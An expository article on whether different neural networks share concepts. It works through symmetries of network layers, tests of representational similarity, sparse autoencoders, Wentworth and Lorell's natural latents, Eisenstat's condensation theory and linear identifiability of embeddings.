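# Interoperability of learned representations across neural networks, and what it implies about the structure of concepts

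## What it means for two minds to share a concept

A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, and its behaviour comes almost entirely from training on examples. Two networks that start from different random settings and train separately end up with different internal numbers, even when they do the same job equally well. Learned representations are interoperable to the extent that someone who has a concept from one network can find or compute the corresponding concept in another with little loss.

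The term "interoperability" comes from a question about people. In *Towards Bayesian Natural Language Semantics In Terms Of Interoperable Mental Content*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Alice and Bob both hear that a fox jumped. Each updates some variable in a private model of the world. Because language works, the two updates must agree in some sense, but it is not obvious what agreement between variables in separate models would consist of. The same puzzle arises with neural networks, except that researchers can inspect every number inside both networks.

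### Layers, activations and points in a space

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each number in the new list comes from one unit, or neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and usually passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights.

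A layer's activations are the numbers its neurons output for a given input, and the full list of these numbers is the network's representation of that input at that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges the representations of many inputs in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. If the layer has two neurons, each photograph shown to the network can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper.

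A concept is something that the network reuses across such points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts. The financial sense of "bank" is one concept and the riverside sense is another. A reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which is present, but each concept stays the same from one sentence to the next. Under this definition, a network may have concepts for which people have no word.

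### Why the raw numbers do not compare

Suppose a layer has two neurons and, for now, no ReLU. The next layer computes a "dog score" with weights W = (2, −1). A photograph of a dog produces activations h = (3, 1), so the score is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5.

Suppose a second network has activations Ah instead of h, where A is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The dog's activations become (2×3 + 1×1, 1×3 + 1×1) = (7, 4). To compensate, the second network uses the weights WA⁻¹ instead of W. The inverse of A has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the new weights are (3, −4), and the score is 3×7 − 4×4 = 5 again. The two networks give the same score for every input, because WA⁻¹ multiplied by Ah is Wh.

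| Photograph | Activations, first network | Activations, second network | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (7, 4) | 5 |
| Wolf | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | 0 |
| Car | (1, 4) | (6, 5) | −2 |

These two networks give identical outputs, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores. Yet comparing their internal representations number by number gives meaningless results, and so does comparing distances. In the first network, the dog lies about 2.2 units from the wolf and 3.6 from the car. In the second, it lies 3.2 from the wolf and 1.4 from the car, so its nearest neighbour has changed from an animal to a vehicle.

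How much of this freedom an ordinary network has depends on the function its layers apply. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes of coordinates before that function have an exact counterpart after it. If the layer is linear, any invertible matrix works. If the layer uses ReLU, the only changes that work are reordering the neurons, multiplying each neuron by its own positive number, and combinations of the two.

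Reordering the neurons along with their weights leaves the score unchanged because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Scaling a neuron by a positive factor can be cancelled in the next layer, because ReLU of twice a number is twice the ReLU of that number. If we double the first neuron and halve the weight that the next layer gives it, the dog's activations become (6, 1), the weights become (1, −1), and the score is still 5. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) writes out the same cancellation for a whole layer, with a diagonal matrix of positive factors in place of A.

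The matrix A from the table fails the ReLU test. Suppose two inputs give totals of (3, −1) and (3, −2) before ReLU. ReLU turns both into (3, 0). If A is applied first, they become (5, 2) and (4, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No matrix applied after ReLU can map (3, 0) to both (5, 2) and (4, 1). A rotation fails in the same way. Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing everything up to that point and retraining the rest. The classifier lost significantly less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

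Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain both situations. Barez and colleagues describe a "residual stream", a running total to which each layer adds its output. No operation on the stream singles out individual neurons, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it leaves the computation unchanged. Inside a layer's own block of neurons, a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the axes there do have meaning. Any change of coordinates in the stream must be the same for all the layers it connects. Most transformers also rescale each vector by its overall size before using it. A rotation doesn't affect this step but a stretch like A does, so not every invertible matrix preserves the computation.

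These exact symmetries describe networks that compute the same function. Separately trained networks compute only approximately the same function, and they differ by more than the symmetries allow. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained image network to the late layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling at the join. The hybrid lost surprisingly little accuracy, less than about 10% at most ReLU layers. But a full linear map at the join did clearly better, so the second network's neurons are not simply the first network's neurons in a different order.

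### Equal behaviour, different insides

Philosophers knew a version of this problem before there were neural networks to test it on. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) compared people who grow up with the same language to "different bushes trimmed and trained to take the shape of identical elephants". The bushes have the same overall shape, but their twigs are arranged differently. One of his examples is two men, one with normal colour vision and one who is red-green colour-blind. Other people have rewarded both for saying "red" in front of red things, and both do it pretty well. The first responds to red light, while the second has painfully learned to combine brightness, saturation, shape and setting so that he calls sunsets and boiled lobsters red, but not grass or live lobsters.

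Quine's actual thesis is stronger and concerns meaning. He imagines two men who would say exactly the same things under every possible stimulation and yet mean different things by them. He admits that a critic could call this a distinction without a difference, so he restates the thesis. One could shuffle all the sentences of a speaker's language, pairing many of them with sentences that are in no sense equivalent, and still preserve the whole pattern of what the speaker is disposed to say. This works because the divergences offset one another, as A and its inverse do in the example above. In Quine's final version, two manuals for translating a language can both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible.

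Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, extend this point to predictive models, which can match on every testable prediction while having radically different internal structures. Quine was studying socially shared usage, so he thought it would be inappropriate to look deep into a speaker's head even if it were feasible. With neural networks it is feasible, so we can ask whether the internal structures of trained systems tend to match after a change of coordinates, even though equal behaviour does not guarantee that they will.

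Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds largely do share concepts, partly because of how children learn words. Suppose a child could attach a new word to any yes-or-no rule about a million-bit image. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules, and each labelled example supplies at most one bit towards choosing between them, so the child would need more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Real children need a handful, sometimes one, so they must rule out nearly all the possible meanings before they hear the word. This is a good argument that each child starts with a short list of candidate meanings. Showing that different children start with the same list requires the further premise that they end up understanding one another. Human children also have similar brains, so the argument does not extend to machines without separate evidence.

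### Five tests of sharing

To say that two networks share a concept can mean at least five things, which call for different experiments.

1. The same information is recoverable from both. A probe, which is a small program trained to read activations, can tell from either network's activations whether the concept is present.
2. Items stand in the same relations. If the first network places wolves nearer to dogs than to cars, so does the second.
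3. A linear map connects the two spaces. One fixed matrix, fitted on some inputs, turns the first network's activations into the second's on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
4. Individual features match one to one. For a given unit in the first network there is one unit in the second that is active on the same inputs.
5. Altering the matched concept has the same effect in both. Turning it up or down changes the two networks' outputs in the same way.

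Passing one of these tests does not always mean passing the ones before it. Some implications do hold: if an accurate linear map exists, a probe that works on the second network will also work on the first, after translation. But in the dog, wolf and car example, an exact linear map connects the two networks, and they still disagree about which photograph is nearest to the dog. Two representations can also have matching neighbours without a linear map between them. Points spaced evenly along a straight line have the same neighbours in the same order as points spaced evenly around a half-circle, but no matrix can turn the line into the half-circle.

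One-to-one matching and equal effects can also occur without each other. In the first network, adding 1 to the first neuron raises the dog score by 2. Matching neuron by neuron fails because no single neuron in the second network has that neuron's value, which is now the difference between the two activations. But adding (2, 1) to the second network's activations also raises its score by 3×2 − 4×1 = 2. Conversely, two networks can have identical activations when only one gives a certain neuron nonzero weight in the next layer. They pass the first four tests perfectly, but altering that neuron changes the output of only one of them.

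Recoverable information is the weakest kind of evidence on the list and the easiest to get. A sufficiently powerful probe can extract almost anything that was in the input from a layer, even if the network doesn't use it. Restricting the probe to a flat boundary between "present" and "absent" helps, but *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that such a boundary can exist without a consistent direction for changing the concept. If there were a consistent direction, changing only the concept's value, say from two objects to three, would always shift the activations by about the same vector. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) separates two directions for one concept in an image network. The decoding direction is used to detect where in a picture the concept is present, and the encoding direction shows how the network's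 prediction changes as the concept's presence varies.

Whether two representations count as the same also depends on which transformations one ignores. In the list given by Klabunde and colleagues, reordering and rotation preserve every distance and angle between points. Multiplying everything by one factor preserves angles, shifting everything by a constant preserves distances, and a general invertible matrix preserves neither. Klabunde and colleagues also report a disagreement over whether to ignore invertible matrices, the most permissive option. Raghu and colleagues argued for doing so, since a following linear layer could undo the matrix. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to such changes, and that with more neurons than test inputs, nearly any two representations would be equivalent. Because of this second, practical problem, a linear map is weak evidence of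 similarity unless it works on new inputs.

### What a concept might be inside a network

So far we have used "concept" to mean a reusable unit of information, without specifying its physical form. Researchers have proposed several forms, and one of them, the SAE feature, needs explaining first.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since neurons with several meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons to go round. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such overlapping directions apart. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list z, often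 many times longer. Its decoder then rebuilds h as Dz, a sum of the columns of a matrix D, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z and so pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting how hard. Researchers usually hold the columns of D at length one, because training could otherwise shrink the entries of z and lengthen the columns to match, which lowers the penalty and makes nothing sparser. The result is a large dictionary of directions of which any one input needs only a few. An SAE feature is one entry of this dictionary: its direction, together with how strongly it is active on each input. To put a name to it, people or automated tools look at the inputs on which it is most active.

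The candidates are these:

- A neuron. The concept is the activation of one unit.
- A linear direction. The concept is a fixed vector in the space of activations; the projection of h onto the vector measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the vector to h strengthens it.
- An SAE feature. The concept is one entry of a learned sparse dictionary.
- A convex region or a cluster. The concept is a zone of the space: a convex one contains every point between any two of its members, and a cluster is a dense clump of points. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) has a related picture in which the regions consist of input data, and a set of neurons corresponds to the inputs on which all of them are active.
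- A curved surface. The values of the concept lie along a bent line or sheet, as the days of the week might lie around a circle.
- A pattern of relations. The concept of a wolf is its place among other concepts, near "dog", further from "car", linked to "pack".
- A latent variable of a world model. The concept is a quantity that the model posits to explain what it observes, as a gambler posits the bias of a die to explain the rolls; natural latents are a special class of these for which translation comes with a guarantee.

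The candidates overlap. A linear direction may coincide with an SAE feature, and the points of a cluster may lie on a curved surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that SAEs cover one curved surface with many small, partly redundant features, so the same part of a network can count as one concept or dozens, depending on the candidate. Finding one structure that works also does not rule out others. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other, unidentified ways.

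Evidence about whether networks share concepts offers a way to choose between the candidates without relying on studies of single networks. If two networks share a concept, translation from one network to the other must preserve whatever makes it that concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses a similar idea. It treats a concept as a relation between a symbol and a set of examples, and calls a translation sound when it attaches different symbols, such as "red" and the Latin "rubrum", to the same objects.

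The inference works by elimination, but many properties survive translation without being concepts. For example, every invertible matrix preserves the number of dimensions that a cloud of points fills. The argument also doesn't cover concepts that only one of the two networks has. Most importantly, which properties survive depends on the differences the translation has to account for. If trained networks differed only in the order and scale of their neurons, "the value of this neuron" would carry over. If they differ by something like the matrix A, that property and the distances between points are lost, but straight lines stay straight and a point between two others stays between them.

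## When one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's

If children can learn a word from a handful of examples, they must start with a short list of candidate meanings. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell turned this argument into requirements for a class of variables in an agent's model of the world. The class must be rich enough to supply the meanings of most everyday words, small enough that a learner can attach a word to the right variable after a few examples, and equivalent across agents in the same environment.

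The first two requirements are in tension. The set of all functions of sensory input, for example, is rich enough but far too large. The third requirement needs a definition. Wentworth and Lorell count two variables as equivalent if each is a function of the other, so that someone who knows the value of Alice's variable can work out the value of Bob's, and vice versa.

### The set-up

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model with observable and latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent Bob uses. They make three assumptions. First, Alice and Bob agree on how to split what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be two halves of a photograph or the state of a room today and tomorrow. Second, Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. Third,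 each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

This last property is mediation. A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once M is known. For example, if you roll a loaded die in two batches without knowing its bias, many sixes in the first batch should make you expect many in the second. If you know the bias exactly, you learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias is a mediator.

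A latent R is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either one alone is enough to determine R. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch reveals it.

A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure the same temperature in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk provide practically no further information about those in a distant chunk.

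Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so we measure the errors in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. The redundancy errors are the entropies H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂), which measure the uncertainty about R that remains once X₁ or X₂ is known. Each is zero exactly when R is a function of that variable. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once M is known.

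### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Suppose M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them. Then R is a function of M, meaning that each value of M determines the value of R. To see why, suppose that for any fixed value of M, two people work out R separately, one from X₁ and the other from X₂. Their answers always agree because R is redundant, and they are independent because M mediates. Independent answers are certain to agree only if neither is random. For example, if R were "yes" with probability p for this value of M, the two people would disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is zero only if p is 0 or 1.

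The approximate version adds up the errors. Once M is known, the remaining uncertainty about R consists of a part that X₁ could resolve and a part that it could not. The part that X₁ could not resolve is at most H(R|X₁). The other part is information that R and X₁ share. Since R can nearly be read off from X₂, this can exceed what X₁ and X₂ share only by H(R|X₂). Altogether,

H(R|M) ≤ mediation error + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

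If a latent is natural, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell use this to suggest, as an unproven intuition, that many kinds of mind will tend to use natural latents. A system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel has reason to keep only the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with losing any single input has reason to track redundant information.

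### The guarantee and its converse

The translation theorem follows because Alice's latent, if natural, is redundant, and Bob's is a mediator by assumption. Any mediator determines any redundant latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. The reverse need not hold, because Bob may keep track of more than Alice does. For example, if Alice thinks of a gas in terms of its temperature and Bob follows every molecule, Bob can work out the temperature, but Alice can't use it to work out what each molecule is doing. Translation works in both directions when both latents are natural.

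For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which is trivially a mediator because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is natural.

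The guarantee uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent, and so does the converse. Neither needs the assumption that she has a mediator, so a redundant latent that explains almost nothing about how X₁ and X₂ are related would translate just as safely. The assumption adds that her latent captures everything the two observables share, and without that she could not count on translating back. The result is therefore about agents who already have a complete explanation of how two parts of the world are related. It doesn't help them find one, and an agent with only a partial explanation can still have translatable concepts.

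The converse also depends on letting Bob choose latents that no sensible agent would use, such as the raw left half of a photograph as an explanation of the right half. If Bob could choose only latents that a reasonable learner might arrive at, Alice might be able to guarantee translation for a larger class of concepts. Wentworth and Lorell limit their claim to the case without further constraints.

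The same absurd choice shows that the theorem does not limit how hard the translation may be. If Bob's latent is half a photograph of a dog, then "dog" is a function of that latent, but computing the function means recognising a dog from pixels. Of the five tests of sharing described earlier, the theorem guarantees only an idealised form of the weakest, that the same information is recoverable by a probe of unrestricted power.

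### A coin and 150 flowers

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times (X₁) and notes the median, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips (X₂). The bias mediates perfectly between X₁ and X₂. The median of X₁ is by definition a function of X₁, and one can nearly always guess it from X₂.

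The exceptions are coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives an estimate of the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the second batch leaves substantial doubt about the first batch's median only if the bias falls in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The median has close to one bit of uncertainty inside that band and almost none outside it, so the average should be about 0.06 bits. Summing over all pairs of head counts gives 0.058. If both redundancy conditions have that much error, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since one of the two errors is zero, the bound tightens to 0.058. Computing the uncertainty directly with a normal approximation gives about 0.04 bits, compared with one bit when the bias is unknown.

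Carol's median, which records only whether heads won, is redundant but not natural. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, and the median does not capture that.

For their 2024 essay, Wentworth and Lorell ran a small test on the iris dataset, which lists the length and width of the petals and sepals of about 150 flowers. They ran a standard clustering program on it twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob. The program models the flowers as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and forces the four measurements to be independent within each cluster, so the cluster label mediates between them perfectly in both models. Their redundancy test was more lenient than the one above, requiring only that the label be recoverable from any three of the four measurements. Leaving out petal width gave the largest error, 0.089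 bits in the first run and 0.177 in the second.

The uncertainty about one run's label when the other's is known is at most the sum of one run's four redundancy errors and the uncertainty about each run's label when all four measurements are known, which was 0.099 bits in both runs. This gives upper bounds of 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits for Alice's label given Bob's, and 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits for Bob's given Alice's. The measured uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions. The labels carry about 1.57 bits each, so knowing one run's label removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the other's.

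The calculation leaves out the condition that the two agents make the same predictions. The two runs made slightly different predictions about the next flower, and Wentworth and Lorell had no way to include that difference in the bounds. The test was also easy because both agents ran the same program on the same four measurements of the same flowers, so they could not disagree about what to measure.

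### Nouns, verbs and adjectives

Wentworth and Lorell sketch a model of rigid objects to get from cluster labels, such as those for flowers, closer to the meanings of words. A simulation might represent a teacup as a cloud of particles, with a position for each particle at each moment. Storing the cup's shape once, along with the path it takes, requires far less data.

The cup's shape is a candidate natural latent over moments in time. You can determine it at any moment, and if the cup has been tumbling for long enough, its shape is the only thing about its state this morning that helps you predict its state tonight. The cup's path is a candidate natural latent over particles. If you know the shape, you can work out how the whole cup moved by following any one particle, and once you know how the whole cup moved, observing one particle doesn't help you predict another.

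The authors then suggest that nouns for rigid objects refer to clusters of shapes and verbs to clusters of paths. "Teacup" would be a cluster of shapes and "free fall" a cluster of movements, and a free-falling teacup combines the two. Since the learner has already formed the clusters, one example is enough to attach a word. They acknowledge that this account is rough. They don't say which features of a shape the clustering should use, and if several objects are on the table, the natural latent over time would describe all their shapes together.

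In other work they try a different account of nouns, with natural latents across objects instead of across the features of one object. The general facts about mai tais, such as their typical chemical composition, would be a natural latent over all mai tais. You could learn these facts by studying one or two glasses closely, and once you knew them, studying one glass would teach you nothing about the next. The two accounts are not equivalent, and the authors acknowledge that they can't both be correct and complete. They now think natural latents across objects suit nouns, and those across the features of a single object suit adjectives. For example, you can learn a car's colour from any patch of its body, and a tree's genome from any part of the tree.

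This still doesn't explain what the redness of a car has in common with the redness of an apple, since each is a latent over the parts of a different object. One proposal is to define a random object that is the car with some probability and the apple otherwise, then look for latents that stay natural whatever that probability is. Another is to look for a set of features, drawn from many objects, that all share a single natural latent. Both proposals are still tentative.

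They predict from this distinction that nouns should translate better than adjectives, because failing to distinguish two kinds of object means missing many differences at once. Many of the features that people use for adjectives, such as colour, sweetness and warmth to the touch, come from human senses. A mind with other senses would start from other features and might find no natural latent that corresponds to "red". Even among people, "red" is presumably a less natural concept for someone blind from birth. One could check this prediction against measured agreement between people and models.

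### Condensation

A natural latent over a scene captures what all its parts share. But some concepts concern the whole scene and others only part of it, and a theory of concepts should include both. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers many latents at once and specifies what each one is about.

In *Condensation*, a review of that paper, Demski (2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor hands over all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk carries. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, it helps to put the equations in their own notebook with both tags. Otherwise, the clerk has to carry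 the same pages twice when a visitor asks about both topics. Compressing the whole library into one dense volume would save shelf space, but the clerk would have to carry that volume for every question. Demski's January 2026 follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, uses the term "local relevance" to mean that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question. Condensation has this property, but compression doesn't.

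In the mathematical version, the answers to the questions are called the given variables, X₁ to Xₙ. Each latent has a scope, the set of given variables it contributes to. The latents whose scopes include X₁ must together determine X₁, and likewise for the other variables. To answer a question about some of the given variables, one reads every latent whose scope includes any of them. For each latent read, one counts its entropy conditional on the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own. The sum of these entropies cannot be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in question. If it equals that minimum for every possible question, the condensation is perfect.

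Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen independently from that topic's two options, cat or dog for animals and hammer or saw for tools. One can store each word whole, or store the topic once with all three words as its scope and add one private bit for each word. If one mistakenly leaves the first word out of the topic's scope, that word has to contain its own copy of the topic.

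| Question about | Minimum (bits) | Each word stored whole | Topic shared by all three | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement with the topic shared by all three words reaches the minimum every time.

Eisenstat's main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each condensed the same variables perfectly. For any set of those variables, Alice's latents whose scope includes the whole set together determine all of Bob's latents that do the same, and vice versa. Individual latents need not match. For example, Alice might store the topic at the top and, lower down, a yes-or-no clue that only words 1 and 2 share. Bob might store the topic and, in place of the clue, whether the clue agrees with the topic. Their lower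 latents differ, but each gives the same information when combined with the topic.

For a pair of variables, this follows from the theorem about mediators. In a perfect condensation, the latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁ and contain no more bits than it does, so X₁ also determines them. The same goes for X₂. Any latent that contributes to both is therefore redundant over them. The number of bits in these shared latents equals the number in the latents that contribute to X₁, plus the number in those that contribute to X₂, minus the number in those that contribute to at least one of the two. Since each of these three counts is at its minimum, the result equals the information that X₁ and X₂ share. The shared latents therefore account for all of that information, so they mediate between X₁ and X₂. Together they form a natural latent over X₁ and X₂, and any two natural latents over the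 same pair determine each other.

Condensation can also handle structure at several levels. Suppose four words share a language, the first two also share a topic, and the last two share a different one. No single latent is natural over all four, because the language alone leaves the first two words correlated and neither topic can be inferred from every word. A condensation can store the language and the two topics in separate latents, each covering only the words that share it. It also has private latents for information specific to a single word, which the theory of natural latents leaves out.

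Perfect condensations are rare, so the approximate case matters more. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes an "almost perfect" kind and outlines what should follow from it, without full proofs. His example is a bag of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of the rolls of, say, two dice. The latents are the biases, plus a private latent for each observation. The example works as long as each die takes part in plenty of observations, few dice contribute to any one observation, and no two dice take part in nearly the same set of observations. He calls latents with clearly different scopes well separated. If Alice's latents and Bob's are both well separated, they should pair off one to one. If only Alice's are, Bob's should fall into groups, one for each of hers. If neither set is, each latent should still follow from a small set of the other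 agent's latents.

Eisenstat doubts that ordinary scenes will have good separation. One would want a latent for both the position of a tree and the shape of one of its branches, but a sample of the tree that misses the branch gives a poorer idea of the tree. In one of his test cases, a random walk, two agents who divide time into intervals at different points get latents that correspond only few-to-one. If visual scenes are like this, we shouldn't expect one-to-one matches between the concepts of two networks, even when both have organised the same information well.

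Kirchner computed the condensation score for features from small language models, including GPT-2 small (2019). Each feature became a yes-or-no concept, and its scope was the set of word positions that it correlated with. On artificial data and on the opening words of children's stories, SAE features scored better than the directions of greatest variation in the activations, which in turn scored better than random directions. On a task in which the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, the directions of greatest variation scored best. When each method was limited to four concepts, the SAE used them for four particular words, while the other method divided the whole list into broad groups. This is evidence that the best way to divide activations into concepts depends on the kind of fact they represent. Kirchner did not check whether two separately obtained condensations correspond,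 so the results are not evidence that networks agree.

### Where the premises give out

The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they make exactly the same predictions, which no two separately trained networks do. The mediation and redundancy conditions both tolerate error, but Wentworth and Lorell reported in 2024 that they did not know how to relax the assumption of equal predictions, and that their first attempt had failed. The proof needs a single probability distribution that covers the observables and both agents' latents. Such a distribution exists when Alice and Bob give X₁ and X₂ the same probabilities, but no distribution can match both models if they differ even slightly. In later work, Wentworth and Lorell describe divergence between the two models as the main loophole in the uniqueness of natural latents. Their best remedy so far is a version of the theory based on the lengths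 of programs instead of probabilities. Results on linear identifiability, which guarantee a linear map between certain kinds of model, also assume equal predictions.

Agreement on how to split the observables is just as important. If X₁ and X₂ are two single flips of Carol's coin, neither provides much information about the bias, and redundancy fails badly. With 1,000 flips in each, the bias is close to natural. Whether a concept is natural therefore depends on how an agent divides the data, and two agents who divide it differently may end up with different concepts. Wentworth is willing to assume that all agents share a notion of what is near what in space and time, which would give them a common way to divide the world. That is plausible for agents that see and move, but less obvious for a network trained on text. Kirchner's results show how much the choice of observables matters. With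 word positions as the observables, the story openings contained shared concepts, while random twelve-word stretches of web text contained almost none that any method could find. Condensation also depends on this choice, because both agents must start from the same given variables. Demski prefers to think of these variables as questions the agents care about, which makes the assumption more explicit but doesn't remove it.

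Often no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observables are independent once that common value is known. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a report of it that is right three times out of four. All four combinations of toss and report can occur, so the only functions that always agree are constants. Knowing a constant doesn't make the toss and the report independent, so they have no exact natural latent. Allowing approximation doesn't help much, because the constant then counts as a natural latent with an error of about 0.19 bits, which is all the information the toss and the report share. A small error therefore means little unless one compares it with the amount of information the observables share.

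Perfect condensation can also be impossible, and Demski points out that sometimes not even an approximation exists. Take two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so no pair shares information that a latent could hold, and each variable has to store its own bit. Yet the three together contain only two bits of information, so answering a question about all of them means retrieving three bits, one more than the minimum. He adds that condensation counts only the information retrieved and ignores the computation needed to use it, which is a serious omission for a theory of how real minds organise what they know.

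### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

Some concepts may depend on how a mind works more than on the world it observes. A reader who commented on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell's account of their research from December 2025, argued that love, humour and probably consciousness come naturally to people but may not to an AI with a different architecture. In the discussion of the 2024 essay, another reader had listed everyday words with the same problem, such as "salient", which presupposes a mind with an attentional spotlight, and "contaminate", which presupposes preferences about what should stay clean. The authors accepted part of this. They thought one could describe an attentional spotlight without modelling most of human learning. For words that carry human values, they conceded that an alien would probably have to model much of how people learn, though it might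 still form such concepts in order to understand people.

Nothing in the text of a joke makes humour a natural latent over its words. But let X₁ and X₂ be the reactions of two large audiences to the same joke. Their laughter is correlated, and an agent that predicts both and explains the correlation must have a latent that mediates between them. If each audience's laughter is enough to tell how funny the joke is, then by the theorem that latent determines how funny it is, whatever the agent's architecture. So humour might have no counterpart in an agent that doesn't model people closely, but could be translatable for one that does. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the agent could tell what people find funny, not that the concept would affect its decisions the way humour affects ours.

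In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell also list what natural latents do not cover. The theory may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but not the law itself. For a gas, it could pick out energy, volume and the number of particles, but not how they are related. It also covers which information has to pass between parts of a system far better than how that information should be represented. They regard natural latents as a first foothold and say they now work mainly on finding the next.

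The theory doesn't specify how a network represents a concept, and this is its most important gap for the question of what a concept is inside a network. Every condition in the theory concerns which variables determine which others, and relabelling a variable's values doesn't affect that. If temperature is a natural latent, so is temperature in Fahrenheit, and so is a code that assigns an arbitrary symbol to each degree and places 20 next to 85. A network could store temperature as a direction, a curved surface or a scattered set of unrelated points, and all three would satisfy the theorem equally well.

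## Why training could lead different networks to the same representation

The theory of natural latents doesn't specify how an agent encodes a concept. We can say more about trained networks because we know how they turn their internal numbers into predictions. Most classifiers and language models end with the same short calculation. If two of them always make the same predictions, that calculation tightly limits how their last hidden layers can differ.

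### One equation for each output

Let x be an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, and let y be a possible output, such as a label or the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network computes a vector f(x), the activations of its last hidden layer, and has learned a vector g(y) for each output. It then sets

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where the dot product f·g multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Researchers call f(x) the embedding and g(y) the unembedding. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks have embeddings of the same length M and give the same probabilities, one invertible matrix turns the embeddings of one into those of the other, provided the outputs are varied enough.

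To derive this, pick an output y₀ as a reference. Dividing p(y|x) by p(y₀|x) cancels the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms then gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the log-odds of y against y₀. A second network (f′, g′) with the same probabilities has the same log-odds, so

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Each output gives one such equation. If the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) for M outputs are the columns of a matrix L, and the corresponding vectors g′(y) − g′(y₀) are the columns of L′, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A depends only on the unembeddings, so the same matrix works for every input.

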